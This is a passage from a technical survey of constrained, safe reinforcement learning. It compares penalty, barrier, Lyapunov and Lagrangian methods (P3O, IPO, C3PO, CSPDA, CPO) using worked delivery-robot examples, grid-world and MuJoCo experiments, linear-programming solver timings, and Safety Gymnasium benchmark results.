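The practical projection also brings back the delay. It adjusts a multiplier by the gradient of the constraint at the current policy, where the distance and the average advantage are both zero, so the gradient is $J_c(\pi_k)-d$, as in the Lagrangian method.

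### Penalties large enough to be exact

A penalty method charges only for cost above the limit. P3O, which Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replaces CPO's constraint with a penalty of fixed weight $\kappa$:

$$\max_\pi\ \sum_s x^{\pi_k}(s)\sum_a\pi(a|s)A_r^{\pi_k}(s,a)-\kappa\max\big\{0,\ \tilde J_c(\pi)-d\big\}.$$

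In the delivery example, taking only the first shortcut is within the limit and saves 4 minutes. Taking both saves 5 minutes but incurs a penalty of $0.2\kappa$, so it is worse whenever $\kappa>5$. A Lagrange multiplier above 20 would make the robot give up the first shortcut too, but P3O penalizes only bumps beyond the first 0.2, so $\kappa$ has no upper limit.

A penalty is exact if it gives the same solutions as the constraint. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, give a short proof for problems with a concave objective, a convex safety cost and at least one strictly feasible solution. Let $\lambda^*$ be the optimal multiplier and $\pi^*$ an optimal feasible policy. For any policy that exceeds the limit and any $\kappa>\lambda^*$,

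$$J_r(\pi)-\kappa\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)\ <\ J_r(\pi)-\lambda^*\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)\ \le\ J_r(\pi^*).$$

The first inequality holds because the excess is positive, and the second because $\pi^*$ maximizes the Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$. Every unsafe policy therefore scores lower than $\pi^*$ on the penalized objective. The P3O theorem, which *CSPO* (2026) restates, also allows $\kappa=\lambda^*$. But in the robot example, taking both shortcuts ties with taking only the first at $\kappa=5$, so ruling out unsafe policies requires $\kappa>\lambda^*$.

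Squaring the excess would make the penalty smooth but no longer exact. If the robot always takes the first shortcut and incurs a penalty of $\kappa(0.2q)^2$ for the second, it does best at $q=12.5/\kappa$ for any $\kappa$ above 12.5. Even $\kappa=100$ leaves $q=0.125$ and 0.225 expected bumps, because the penalty for a small enough violation is almost zero.

The correct multiplier is unknown, and setting $\kappa$ very large to be safe increases P3O's worst-case approximation error. P3O predicts cost from states the old policy visited, and this error grows in proportion to $\kappa\sqrt\delta$, where $\delta$ is the average KL divergence. P3O either raises $\kappa$ gradually up to a cap or keeps it fixed and rescales the advantages to a standard size. It also clips the predicted cost pessimistically, so making a costly action more than 20% less likely doesn't lower the predicted cost any further,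 but making it more likely always raises the predicted cost by the full amount.

P3O can start from an unsafe policy without changing its objective. Its penalty is exact at every update if the update uses the new policy's state visits and solves the penalized problem completely, but the practical version does neither. While the predicted cost is below the limit, the penalty has no gradient, so it doesn't slow the policy's approach to the limit, and an update may cross the limit before the penalty takes effect.

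### Log barriers and the central path

IPO makes the penalty act before the policy reaches the limit. It adds a logarithmic barrier to the reward objective:

$$\max_\pi\ J_r(\pi)+\frac1t\log\big(d-J_c(\pi)\big).$$

IPO's barrier falls to minus infinity as the slack falls to zero. It is undefined for an unsafe policy, so training has to start with a policy strictly inside the limit. Unlike CPO, IPO can handle a limit on average cost per step, and each further limit only adds another barrier.

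In the delivery example, the solution has the robot take the first shortcut with probability $1-1/(4t)$ and never take the second, provided $t\ge1/4$. The robot saves $4-1/t$ minutes, or 3.95 when $t=20$. Liu and colleagues bound the loss by $m/t$ for $m$ limits, and the robot's loss equals this bound. A larger $t$ reduces the loss, but it also slowed convergence in their tests.

The proof finds a point where the gradients of the reward and barrier cancel and treats it as the best solution to a Lagrangian problem. That step is valid in a convex problem, such as the occupancy-measure program, but a neural network can have many such points that aren't optimal. Even in the convex case, the theorem covers only the final solution, so a finite gradient step can still jump across the barrier during training.

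As $t$ grows, the barrier solutions trace a curve called the central path, which approaches the constrained optimum from inside the safe region. In the delivery example, the robot uses the first shortcut more and more but never the second. Neural networks may get stuck, as safe policy iteration does, if they reach a curved safety boundary while still far from the best policy.

C-TRPO follows the central path approximately, by including a barrier in its trust region, but requires second-order updates. C3PO, the newer method of Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, replaces this with a first-order penalty. If an update uses a fraction $f$ of the current slack, a logarithmic version of C-TRPO's barrier requires

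$$-\log(1-f)-f\le\delta_B.$$

The left side increases with $f$, so this is the same as a simple limit $f\le w$. For example, $\delta_B\approx0.0013$ corresponds to $w=0.05$. With current slack $b=d-J_c(\pi_k)$, C3PO subtracts the penalty

$$\kappa\max\big\{0,\ \tilde J_c(\pi)-J_c(\pi_k)-\min(b,\,wb)\big\}.$$

When the policy is safe, the minimum is $wb$, so an update can use a fraction $w$ of the slack without penalty. When the policy is unsafe, $b$ is negative and the minimum is $b$, which gives the P3O penalty. Setting $w=1$ gives the P3O penalty in both cases.

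Suppose the robot starts with no shortcuts, $w=0.05$, and the trust region doesn't restrict it. The first update can add $0.05\times0.2=0.01$ bumps. The first shortcut saves more time per bump, so the robot uses the whole amount there and raises $p$ to 0.05. After $k$ updates, $p=1-0.95^k$ and $q=0$. The robot saves about 3.8 minutes after 60 updates, and the saving approaches 4 minutes without breaking the limit. The small updates of Satija and colleagues use the slack at the same rate on this map but can split it between the junctions.

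The penalty moves closer to the limit as the slack shrinks, so C3PO avoids IPO's permanent loss of $1/t$. If the predictions and each update were exact, every policy would keep at least a fraction $1-w$ of the previous slack. However, Milosevic and colleagues prove only that the penalty is exact for each idealized update, and leave guarantees for the full algorithm to future work. They report that the policies were feasible for most training iterations, but training ended above the limit on two of their eight tasks.

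### Tightening the limit by a margin

Primal-dual methods, which update the policy and multipliers together, often finish slightly over the limit because their errors haven't reached zero. A conservative version uses the tighter limit $J_c(\pi)\le d-\zeta$, with $\zeta$ large enough to cover the remaining error. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach to obtain zero expected violation.

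The CSPDA algorithm assumes finitely many states and actions, a strictly feasible policy, and a generative model (a simulator that returns a next state for any chosen state and action). It maintains an estimated occupancy measure and multipliers for the safety limit and the flow constraints. At each iteration, it samples a state-action pair, mostly according to the current occupancy measure but sometimes uniformly, and uses the simulated transition to update the estimate and the multipliers. After $N$ iterations, it averages the occupancy measures and extracts a policy. The error of the average shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, so $\zeta$ can shrink at the same rate.

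The reward lost to the margin depends on the slack $\varphi$ of the strictly feasible policy. Giving that policy's occupancy measure weight $\zeta/\varphi$ in a mixture with the optimal one leaves at least $\zeta$ of slack. The loss is therefore at most a fraction $\zeta/\varphi$ of the largest possible reward. The delivery robot has $\varphi=0.2$ if it takes no shortcuts. With $\zeta=0.02$, it takes the first shortcut on 90% of trips and saves 3.6 minutes, 10% less than without the margin.

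Bai and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated queue, averaging over 100 runs. It ended slightly over the limits without the margin, but stayed within them and earned a similar reward when the margin was added. The number of samples needed to reach a final loss of $\epsilon$ grows as $1/\epsilon^2$. Triple-Q, an earlier method with zero violation, needed samples on the order of $1/\epsilon^5$ but didn't require a generative model. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the same tightening to policies with adjustable parameters, trained by natural policy gradients.

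CSPDA's guarantee covers only the policy extracted from the average at the end, and it holds only in expectation over the algorithm's random samples, so an individual run could return an infeasible policy. The intermediate policies have no guarantee, although in this setting the agent doesn't have to run them outside the simulator.

Tightening the limit doesn't remove the Lagrangian method's initial delay either. With $\zeta=0.02$, the delivery robot's Lagrange multiplier rises by $5\times(0.4-0.18)=1.1$ per update instead of 1. It still takes five updates to exceed 5, so the first five policies each cause 0.4 bumps.

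## What caution costs in reward and computing time when the model is known

When every transition probability is known, there are no estimation errors, so any reward a method loses comes from its caution or from numerical problems. Chow and colleagues compared the step-wise, super-martingale, Lagrangian and Lyapunov methods in this setting, along with the exact linear program, whose solution is the best feasible policy.

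### A grid with obstacles

A robot crosses a grid of 25 × 25 cells by moving to one of the four neighbouring cells at a time. With probability 0.05 it slips and moves to a random neighbour instead. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 1,000. The safety cost rises by 1 each time the robot is on an obstacle, and the limit is 5. A run lasts at most 200 moves. The robot starts in one corner, and the goal is at a random position along an opposite edge.

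Chow and colleagues varied the share of cells with obstacles from 0 to 0.5 and averaged each result over 20 trials. Every method started from the policy with the lowest possible safety cost. They ran both surrogates with value iteration and with policy iteration.

| Method | Within the limit? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Step-wise surrogate | Yes | Close to the starting policy |
| Super-martingale surrogate | Yes | Close to the starting policy |
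| Safe policy iteration | Yes | Good at every obstacle density |
| Safe value iteration | Yes | Near-optimal with few obstacles, worse with many |
| Lagrangian | Not with many obstacles | Near-optimal in most settings |

They plotted the returns with 80% confidence intervals and described the differences in words. The usual 95% intervals would be about 1.5 times as wide.

A method can do well on this test at low obstacle densities without handling the safety limit well, because the limit hardly restricts the best policy there. With no slips, the shortest trip averages 36 moves, so a robot that ignored obstacles would cross about $36\rho$ of them at density $\rho$. This number stays below the limit of 5 until $\rho$ reaches about 0.14.

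### Why the surrogates barely improved the policy

The step-wise rule allows 0.025 expected crossings per move, and slips alone account for much of this. If a slip is equally likely to send the robot to any neighbouring cell, each adjacent obstacle adds $0.05/4=0.0125$ expected crossings, even when the robot aims for a free cell.

| Adjacent obstacles | Expected crossings when aiming for a free cell | Allowed chance of aiming for an obstacle |
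|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No obstacle to cross |
| 1 | 0.0125 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0375 | No action meets the rule |

Three adjacent obstacles are enough for a cell to fail the rule, although passing through it uses less than 1% of the limit. A robot that made 40 moves through such cells would cross only $40\times0.0375=1.5$ obstacles on average. The rule also practically forbids deliberate crossings, since at a cell with one adjacent obstacle the robot may aim for the obstacle only about once in 76 moves.

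Cells with three or more adjacent obstacles are common. If obstacles are scattered independently, these cells make up about 8% of the grid's interior at an obstacle density of 0.3 and 31% at 0.5. Trying to avoid these cells doesn't solve the problem, because a series of slips can carry the robot to any cell and the rule has to hold in every cell.

The super-martingale surrogate does even worse when the robot can slip. Its recursion rounds costs up to the limit of 5, so every cell except the goal has a surrogate cost of at least 5. An obstacle more than one move from the goal therefore has a surrogate cost of at least $1+5=6$. Any cell from which the robot might slip onto that obstacle then has an average surrogate cost above 5, unless it is next to the goal. The same is true of the cells before it, all the way back to the start, so a single such obstacle is enough to put the starting cell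 over the limit.

Taken literally, the super-martingale surrogate therefore has no solution on these grids once there are obstacles, and the step-wise surrogate has none on most of them. Chow and colleagues still report feasible policies for both, but they don't explain what their code did when a surrogate ruled out every action in a cell. Keeping the starting policy in those cells would be a natural choice, and would explain why the returns stayed close to that policy's.

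The 200-move maximum, more than five times the average shortest trip, also makes the step-wise rule look worse. With a maximum of 130 moves, the allowance would be 0.038 and cells with three adjacent obstacles would pass. A cell with obstacles on all four sides would still fail, because every move from it leads onto an obstacle.

Safe policy iteration avoids this difficulty because its risk allowance covers only added cost, and the baseline's cost already includes the slips. The allowance can also grow as the policy improves. Suppose the baseline wanders among free cells for all 200 moves with almost no crossings. A constant allowance is about 0.025, the same as under the step-wise rule. Once a later policy reaches the goal in 40 moves with 1 expected crossing, the allowance rises to $4/40=0.1$.

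### How much the returns reveal

The reward for arriving is so large that the return mostly measures whether the robot arrives, which makes it a crude measure of how much caution hurts performance. A robot that arrives after 36 moves scores 964. Ten unnecessary moves lower this to 954, a loss of about 1%, while failing to arrive within 200 moves gives −200. If a policy is chosen only to minimize safety cost, the only incentive to head for the goal is that arriving ends the robot's exposure to slips.

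In the grid, every obstacle has the same safety cost, and going around an isolated one adds at most two moves. Splitting the allowance badly therefore adds only a few moves, which is a small loss against a return of more than 900. This may help explain why safe policy iteration does well in the grid but can get stuck in the delivery example, where the two shortcuts differ greatly in time saved per bump.

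Chow and colleagues attribute the decline of safe value iteration to numerical instability but don't trace its source. One possible source is the linear program for the allowances, which assigns all the slack to the least-visited state. If the robot can reach some cell only through six slips in a row, the expected number of visits to that cell is on the order of $0.0125^6\approx4\times10^{-12}$. A slack of 5 becomes an allowance of about $10^{12}$, in a calculation where the other costs are close to 1. Safe policy iteration uses the same program, so this can't be the whole explanation. But safe policy iteration guarantees, in exact arithmetic, that reward never falls from one iteration to the next, and safe value iteration doesn't.

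The Lagrangian violations also depend on the implementation. Chow and colleagues state in their appendix that strong duality holds for this problem, so using the best multiplier gives the same optimal value as imposing the safety limit. With a known model, a planner can find that multiplier by binary search, solving an ordinary unconstrained problem at each step. If a multiplier just below the best one gives a policy that breaks the limit, and one just above it gives a policy that stays under the limit, the robot can choose between the two policies at random before each run. With the right probabilities, the average cost equals the limit and the average reward is optimal. The violations are therefore evidence against how the experiment searched for the multiplier, not against using multipliers in planning.

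This one domain shows that dividing the limit by the maximum run length can waste most of it and that another method can stay safe on the same task without doing so, but not how large the difference usually is. The people who designed safe policy iteration also chose the limit, run length and rewards, and implemented the competing methods. A fairer test would include tasks where the value of taking a risk differs widely between states, since safe policy iteration is weakest there.

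### Time on a 60 × 60 grid

The case for safe policy iteration over the exact linear program is speed. Chow and colleagues timed both on a 60 × 60 grid, where each iteration of their methods took about 25 seconds. Multiplying that time by the number of iterations gives the totals below.

| Method | Iterations | Total time | Measured speed-up | $\lvert\mathcal S\rvert\lvert\mathcal A\rvert/K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
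| Exact linear program | – | Over 9,500 s | – | – |
| Safe policy iteration | 60 | About 1,500 s | Over 6 times | 240 |
| Safe value iteration | 200 | About 5,000 s | Almost 2 times | 72 |

The last column comes from the stated complexities. With $|\mathcal S|$ states, $|\mathcal A|$ actions and $K$ iterations, Chow and colleagues put the work of their methods at

$$O\big(K|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|^3+K|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|^2\big),$$

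compared with $O(|\mathcal S|^3|\mathcal A|^3)$ for the exact program. The first term covers the small linear programs at each state, and the second covers computing the values. With many states, the second term dominates and the ratio between the methods is about $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|/K$. For 3,600 cells, 4 actions and 60 iterations, this is $14{,}400/60=240$.

These formulas leave out constants, so they don't predict actual running times. The speed advantage also depends on $K$, the number of iterations. In the worst case, safe policy iteration needs on the order of $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\,T\log T$ iterations, which would make it slower than the exact program. Chow and colleagues argue that $K$ is much smaller in practice, and the 60 iterations on this grid support that claim.

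The measured 25 seconds are for the policy optimization step, in which the planner solves 3,600 small linear programs at about 7 milliseconds each. This is unexpected, because by the formulas these programs should take about 1/900 as much work as computing the values. A solution needs to mix at most two of the four actions, so a planner could check the four single actions and the six pairs instead of calling a general solver. That would take far less time, so safe policy iteration could run much faster than it did in this test.

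### What a different solver would change

The exact program could run much faster too. Chow and colleagues solved the small programs with `linprog`, a function in the open-source Python library SciPy, but they don't name the solver for the exact program. If they used the same function, its default settings may have slowed it down. In an early version of SciPy, `linprog(method='interior-point')` treated constraint matrices as dense by default, so it processed every zero. The documentation recommended sparse handling for any problem with mostly zeros in its constraint matrices and more than about 100 constraints or variables.

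The exact program for the 60 × 60 grid is far above that size. It has 14,400 variables and 3,600 flow constraints, so the constraint matrix has about 52 million entries, almost all of them zero. Each action leads to at most four other cells, so each column has at most five nonzero entries. The whole matrix therefore has at most 72,000 nonzero entries, or 0.14% of the total. SciPy has since replaced the old method with HiGHS, an open-source solver that it describes as "faster and more robust".

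Later timings of similar programs are much shorter. In *MULTIGAIN 2.0*, Bals, Evangelidis and colleagues (2023) solved full linear programs for grids of 64 × 64 cells on an ordinary desktop computer. Their planner maximized the long-run average reward, subject to limits on how often the agent is in certain states and to rules about the order of events. Tracking progress on those rules as well as the agent's position can require several copies of the grid. The three types of problem with a reward to maximize took an average of 5, 10 and 80 seconds with the commercial solver Gurobi, and 2, 4 and 161 seconds with the free solver lp_solve.

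Even at 128 × 128 cells, more than four times as many as in the 60 × 60 test, average running times for problems with a reward ranged from 107 to 883 seconds. Bals and colleagues also found that extra limits added fairly little computing time. Going from 10 to 500 limits on the 64 × 64 grid raised the average time from about 1 to 2.3 seconds for the easiest type of problem and from about 6 to 27 seconds for the hardest.

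The choice of solver can change computing time by more than the factor of 6 between safe policy iteration and the exact program. *PDHG-Unrolled Learning-to-Optimize Method for Large-Scale Linear Programming* (2024) compares solvers on PageRank problems, which rank the nodes of a network. With 10,000 nodes, these programs have about 80,000 nonzero coefficients, similar to the grid. PDLP, a first-order solver, took 1.1 seconds, while Gurobi took between 41 and 274 seconds, depending on which of its algorithms it ran. With 100,000 nodes, PDLP took 71 seconds and Gurobi had not finished after 15,000 seconds.

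That test restricted Gurobi to one processor thread and turned off presolve, the step that simplifies a problem before solving it. Other comparisons are more mixed. *PDLP* (2025) reports that Gurobi is much faster than the PDLP solver on most of the relatively small problems in its tests. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) reports that a first-order solver on a graphics processor was 5.7 times as fast as Gurobi on medium-sized general problems and 4.6 times as fast on large ones, again without presolve.

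These experiments ran different problems on different computers from the 60 × 60 test, but they make it likely that the 9,500 seconds were due more to the solver and its settings than to the difficulty of the exact program. For a known model with a few thousand states, the exact program is probably the better first choice, because it loses no reward and should finish in minutes or less.

Safe policy iteration still has an advantage when computing time is limited. A planner that stops it after ten iterations, or about 250 seconds in the 60 × 60 test, has a feasible policy at least as good as the one it started with. A linear-programming solver stopped early may return a table that breaks the flow constraints or the safety limit. *PDLP* addresses this with feasibility polishing, a step designed to find solutions that satisfy the constraints to tight tolerances, even if the objective is only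 close to optimal.

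## Whether the limit holds when policies are neural networks

A planner can solve a small linear program at each of 3,600 grid cells, but a robot with camera input has far too many possible states to list. The robot also has no model from which to compute the safety cost, so it has to learn the cost from experience. The Lyapunov proof requires the constraint to hold at every state and to use correct values, and a neural network meets both requirements only approximately.

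### Linear programs on sampled states

To adapt their planning methods, Chow and colleagues train neural networks called critics to estimate value functions, and they solve the linear program only at states from the agent's recorded experience.

With a constant risk allowance, the Lyapunov function is the expected safety cost still to come plus the allowance times the expected number of steps still to come. Two critics are therefore enough. One, $\hat Q_c$, estimates the remaining safety cost under the current policy, and the other, $\hat Q_T$, estimates the remaining steps. The algorithm combines them into

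$$\hat Q_L(s,a)=\hat Q_c(s,a)+\hat\varepsilon\,\hat Q_T(s,a),\qquad \hat\varepsilon=\frac{d-\hat J_c(\pi_k)}{\hat T(\pi_k)},$$

where $\hat J_c(\pi_k)$ and $\hat T(\pi_k)$ are the critics' predictions for a whole episode. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and add the experience to a store called a replay buffer.
2. Draw a random batch from the buffer and train the critics for reward, safety cost and remaining steps.
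3. Solve the linear program for the action probabilities at each state in the batch.
4. Train the policy network to reproduce those probabilities.

The last step, distillation, minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the average of the KL divergences from each of the two policies to their midpoint. A solution to the linear program needs at most two actions and gives the rest zero probability. KL divergence can be infinite when one policy never takes an action that the other does, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence suits this task because it is always finite.

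Chow and colleagues build two algorithms this way. Safe DQN resembles safe value iteration, because it trains the reward critic towards the value of the best permitted choice at the next state. Safe policy improvement resembles safe policy iteration and trains the reward critic on the current policy. Each of its updates can also stop part of the way to the new policy, which makes learning more stable.

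Distillation weakens the guarantee even if the critics are perfect. Suppose the network's action probabilities differ from the linear program's solution by a total variation distance of 0.01 at every step, and the expected total cost of actions at the same state differs by up to 2. Over 100 steps, this can add $100\times0.01\times2=2$ to the expected safety cost.

### Learning runs in the grid world

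Chow and colleagues tested both algorithms on their 25 × 25 grid, with limits of 1 and 5 expected obstacle crossings. In one version the agent received its position as a list of 625 numbers, with a 1 for its own cell and 0 for the rest, and in the other it received a picture of the whole map. In each training iteration, the algorithms collected one episode of 100 steps and then trained on 10 batches of 128 samples. They replaced the baseline policy only every 50 iterations.

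To make the task harder, Chow and colleagues started from a randomized policy. The feasibility proof requires a feasible baseline, so it didn't apply until the agent had found one. They report that every policy after that stayed within the limit. The safe algorithms also earned good returns, in some cases close to those of the same algorithms without a limit.

The comparison was a Lagrangian method with a multiplier chosen by extensive grid search. It often earned less reward and broke the limit more readily, and its results depended heavily on the starting conditions. With a limit of 5 and the position as input, it didn't stay safe throughout training. Learning the multiplier by gradient steps gave similar or worse results.

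Chow and colleagues plot the safety costs but don't count the unsafe policies or the episodes before the first safe one. The result is encouraging for a task with simple dynamics, where the agent can visit most cells many times.

### How critic errors become violations

Suppose the estimates in $\hat Q_L$ are wrong by at most $\xi$ for every action, and the new policy meets the estimated constraint at every state. It can then exceed the true constraint at state $s$ by at most $2\xi\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi_B(\cdot|s))$. Adding these errors over an episode of at most $T$ steps gives

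$$J_c(\pi)\le d+\zeta+2\xi T\max_s\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi_B(\cdot|s)\big),$$

where $\zeta$ is the amount by which the algorithm underestimates the baseline's own cost. (This assumes a correct estimate of the baseline's episode length.) With 100 steps, an error of 0.01 and a complete change of actions, the last term is 2. A policy that seems to meet a limit of 1 could therefore have an expected cost of 3.

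CPO is subject to the same two errors, and to a third because it predicts cost from the states that the old policy visited. The Lyapunov constraint removes the third error, but only if the critics are accurate in the states that the new policy visits.

In the changed delivery map, a robot that takes no shortcuts never reaches the second junction. A planner can compute the risk there from the model, but a critic has no data from that junction and has to extrapolate. Suppose the critic estimates 0.2 bumps for the second shortcut when the true value is 0.4. The constant allowance then lets the robot take the first shortcut on half its trips and always take the second once it gets there. This causes $0.1+0.5\times0.4=0.3$ bumps per trip, above the limit of 0.2.

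### Projecting the parameters

When actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the linear program for even a single state would need infinitely many variables. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* replaces the linear program with a projection of either the network's parameters or its actions.

Parameter projection linearizes the Lyapunov constraint around the current parameters $\theta_k$. At each state, it requires

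$$(\theta-\theta_k)^\top\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}[Q_L(s,a)]\le\varepsilon.$$

There is one such constraint for every state, so the algorithm averages them over $M$ sampled states. The allowance is the constant $(1-\gamma)(d-J_c(\pi_k))$, which makes $Q_L$ differ from the ordinary cost value $Q_c$ only by a constant. A constant has no effect on the gradient, so the averaged constraint becomes

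$$J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}(\theta-\theta_k)^\top\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}[Q_c(s_i,a)]\le d.$$

The coefficient of $\theta-\theta_k$ is a standard estimate of the gradient of the expected safety cost, which CPO calls $b$. With $e=J_c(\pi_k)-d$, the limit becomes $e+b^\top(\theta-\theta_k)\le0$, the same as CPO's linearized limit. The PPO-based version also penalizes KL divergence from the current policy. CPO without its line search is therefore a special case of parameter projection.

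Averaging makes the problem solvable but gives up the Lyapunov guarantee, because a policy can exceed the allowance at some states if it stays below at others. On the delivery map with the bypass, CPO's constraint allows an update that is predicted to cause 0.2 bumps but actually causes 0.25. Separate Lyapunov constraints at the two junctions, with a constant allowance, would permit shortcut probabilities of 0.5 and about 0.67, which cause exactly 0.2 bumps.

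### Projecting the action

Action projection keeps a separate constraint at each state the robot encounters. The policy network proposes an action $u$, and a final layer replaces it with the closest action that satisfies

$$g(s)^\top\big(a-\pi_B(s)\big)\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\pi_B(s)$ is the baseline's action and $g(s)$ is the gradient of $Q_L$ with respect to the action, taken at the baseline's action. With one safety limit, the solution is

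$$a=u-\lambda\,g(s),\qquad \lambda=\max\Big\{0,\frac{g(s)^\top(u-\pi_B(s))-\varepsilon}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\Big\}.$$

Suppose the baseline's action is 0, the network outputs 3, the gradient is 2 and the allowance is 4. The network's action would add 6 to the expected cost, so $\lambda=(6-4)/4=0.5$ and the layer lowers the action to 2, which adds 4. The published formula has a plus sign in front of $\lambda$, which would instead raise the action to 4 and add 8 to the expected cost, twice the allowance, so code needs a minus sign.

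The original safety layer predicts one step ahead, whereas $Q_L$ covers the rest of the run. The new layer can respond to dangers still many steps away, if the critic has learned about them. It is also differentiable, so the agent can train the policy and the layer together by ordinary gradient methods. But the constraint is a linear approximation around the baseline's action. If the true cost rises faster than this approximation further from that action, the layer can allow an action whose cost exceeds the limit.

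### Simulated robots

*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* tests both projections on four tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Each projection has a version based on PPO, which learns from the current policy's data, and one based on deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an off-policy algorithm that can also learn from data collected by earlier policies.

| Task | What adds 1 to the safety cost | Steps per run | Limit |
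|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Safe | Each step at a speed above 1 | 200 | 50 |
| Point-Circle | Each step outside a strip around the centre | 65 | 7 |
| Point-Gather | Each bomb collected | 15 | 4 with DDPG, 2 with PPO |
| Ant-Gather | Each bomb collected | Up to 500 | 10 with DDPG, 5 with PPO |

The comparison included unconstrained DDPG and PPO, as well as a Lagrangian method with a tuned starting multiplier. The learning curves show 10 runs, each with a different random seed.

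The Lyapunov methods quickly brought the safety cost below the limit, while the Lagrangian method's cost kept crossing it. Action projection often learned faster than parameter projection and violated the limit less. The DDPG versions usually learned faster, but the PPO versions controlled the cost better. The exceptions were in Point-Circle, where the Lagrangian method with DDPG earned a much higher return than the Lyapunov methods but broke the limit more often, and with PPO matched them on both return and safety.

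The method labeled CPO in the experiment is the PPO version of parameter projection, without CPO's line search. The designers left out the search to avoid the extra computation and to compare methods that all train by ordinary gradients. The line search checks a step against sampled estimates of cost before accepting it, so omitting the search could make CPO less safe. The results therefore don't establish that action projection is safer than CPO as Achiam and colleagues designed it.

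The tasks and tuning also make the curves weaker evidence about safety. Ant-Gather starts with 8 bombs, so a limit of 10 can restrict the agent only if bombs reappear or can count more than once. In both gathering tasks, the reward already includes a penalty for each bomb, so even an unconstrained agent has a reason to avoid them. For every method, the researchers searched over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings, and reported the best combination of return and constraint satisfaction. On a physical robot, the discarded training runs would also need to be safe.

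### From simulation to an office

In the same paper, a simulated robot learned to drive to goals 5 to 10 metres away in a building of 22 by 18 metres. The robot sensed distances with a laser scanner and had no map. The safety cost measured its speed during collisions, so touching a wall lightly added less cost than ramming it. A run counted as a success if the robot reached its goal before its total safety cost reached the limit.

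The Lyapunov methods succeeded more often than the Lagrangian method, but every algorithm ended training above the cost limit of 100. The paper attributes the violations to function approximation error, the task's randomness and an overly strict limit. The size of the violations is hard to interpret because the published cost formula divides the collision speed by the run length of 100 steps. Under that formula, a total cost of 100 would require an average collision speed of 100 units over the whole run, so the plotted costs presumably use another scale.

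In a larger building of 60 by 47 metres, with goals up to 15 metres away, all methods succeeded less often as the distance grew. The safe methods kept an advantage over both the unconstrained and the Lagrangian methods on the harder trips.

The researchers then ran the DDPG policy with action projection on a real Fetch robot in an office. The robot travelled about 500 metres over five repetitions of 12 trips, through narrow corridors and among people walking by, and avoided fixed and moving obstacles. When it found no clear path, it sometimes stopped instead of squeezing past. It also wobbled in a way it hadn't in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped.

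This is good evidence that the trained policy transfers to a physical robot. Training took place in simulation, however, so the result isn't evidence about safe training. No competing method was tested on the robot for comparison.

### CPO and the Lagrangian baselines

Later in 2019, Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym, a collection of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. CPO failed to stay within its limits on these tasks, while simpler Lagrangian versions of PPO and of trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the method CPO builds on, did better. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's failure to approximation error.

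In a newer comparison, Milosevic and colleagues tested C-TRPO and nine other methods on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, evaluating the final policy separately from the policies during training. In four tasks, simulated robots earn reward for distance travelled but incur a safety cost for moving too fast. In the other four, vehicles or other simple robots pursue goals while avoiding unsafe states. They trained each method for 10 million steps with 5 seeds per task.

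The table gives results for nine of the methods on one task of each kind. It also shows the number of tasks on which the final cost was above 25, the benchmark's usual limit. Lower cost regret is better.

| Method | AntVelocity return | Final cost | Cost regret | PointGoal return | Final cost | Cost regret | Tasks ending above 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO | 3,099 | 18.8 | 244 | 20.9 | 29.6 | 2,460 | 3 of 8 |
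| CPO | 3,107 | 25.1 | 1,324 | 20.4 | 28.2 | 2,532 | 5 of 8 |
| PCPO | 1,710 | 17.7 | 251 | 18.8 | 28.9 | 2,674 | 3 of 8 |
| FOCOPS | 2,942 | 28.1 | 2,258 | 17.6 | 33.7 | 5,918 | 5 of 8 |
| CUP | 3,092 | 25.1 | 3,161 | 22.4 | 45.2 | 11,716 | 5 of 8 |
| P3O | 3,123 | 21.2 | 11 | 5.7 | 17.1 | 1,215 | 2 of 8 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 3,002 | 20.8 | 2,774 | 18.5 | 28.4 | 4,095 | 1 of 8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3,211 | 28.9 | 1,768 | 9.4 | 22.5 | 5,136 | 4 of 8 |
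| CPPO-PID | 3,205 | 26.2 | 1,417 | 6.1 | 21.8 | 2,234 | 3 of 8 |

(CPPO-PID is a Lagrangian method that adjusts its multiplier with a controller from engineering, which also responds to accumulated violations and to how fast the cost is changing.)

CPO's final policies did worse than TRPO-Lagrangian's, as in the older results, but its cost regret was lower than both TRPO-Lagrangian's and PPO-Lagrangian's on all eight tasks. A team that trains in a simulator and deploys only the final policy might reasonably prefer TRPO-Lagrangian, but CPO was the safer of the two for a robot that learns while deployed.

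### How the newer methods rank

In a comparison run by its designers, C-TRPO matched the returns of the highest-return methods when averaged over the tasks, ended within the limit, and had much lower cost regret than those methods. Its cost regret was less than a fifth of CPO's on AntVelocity, less than a tenth on HalfCheetahVelocity and less than a third on HopperVelocity. The two methods' cost regrets were within 5% of each other on three of the four navigation tasks, and CPO's was lower on HumanoidVelocity.

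FOCOPS and CUP earned high returns but accumulated many violations. PCPO had about as little cost regret as C-TRPO overall, but lower returns. P3O had the least regret of all but earned less reward, almost entirely because of the navigation tasks. It did about as well as C-TRPO on the four speed-limited tasks, but on RacecarCircle it earned 0.9, compared with 30.3 for C-TRPO.

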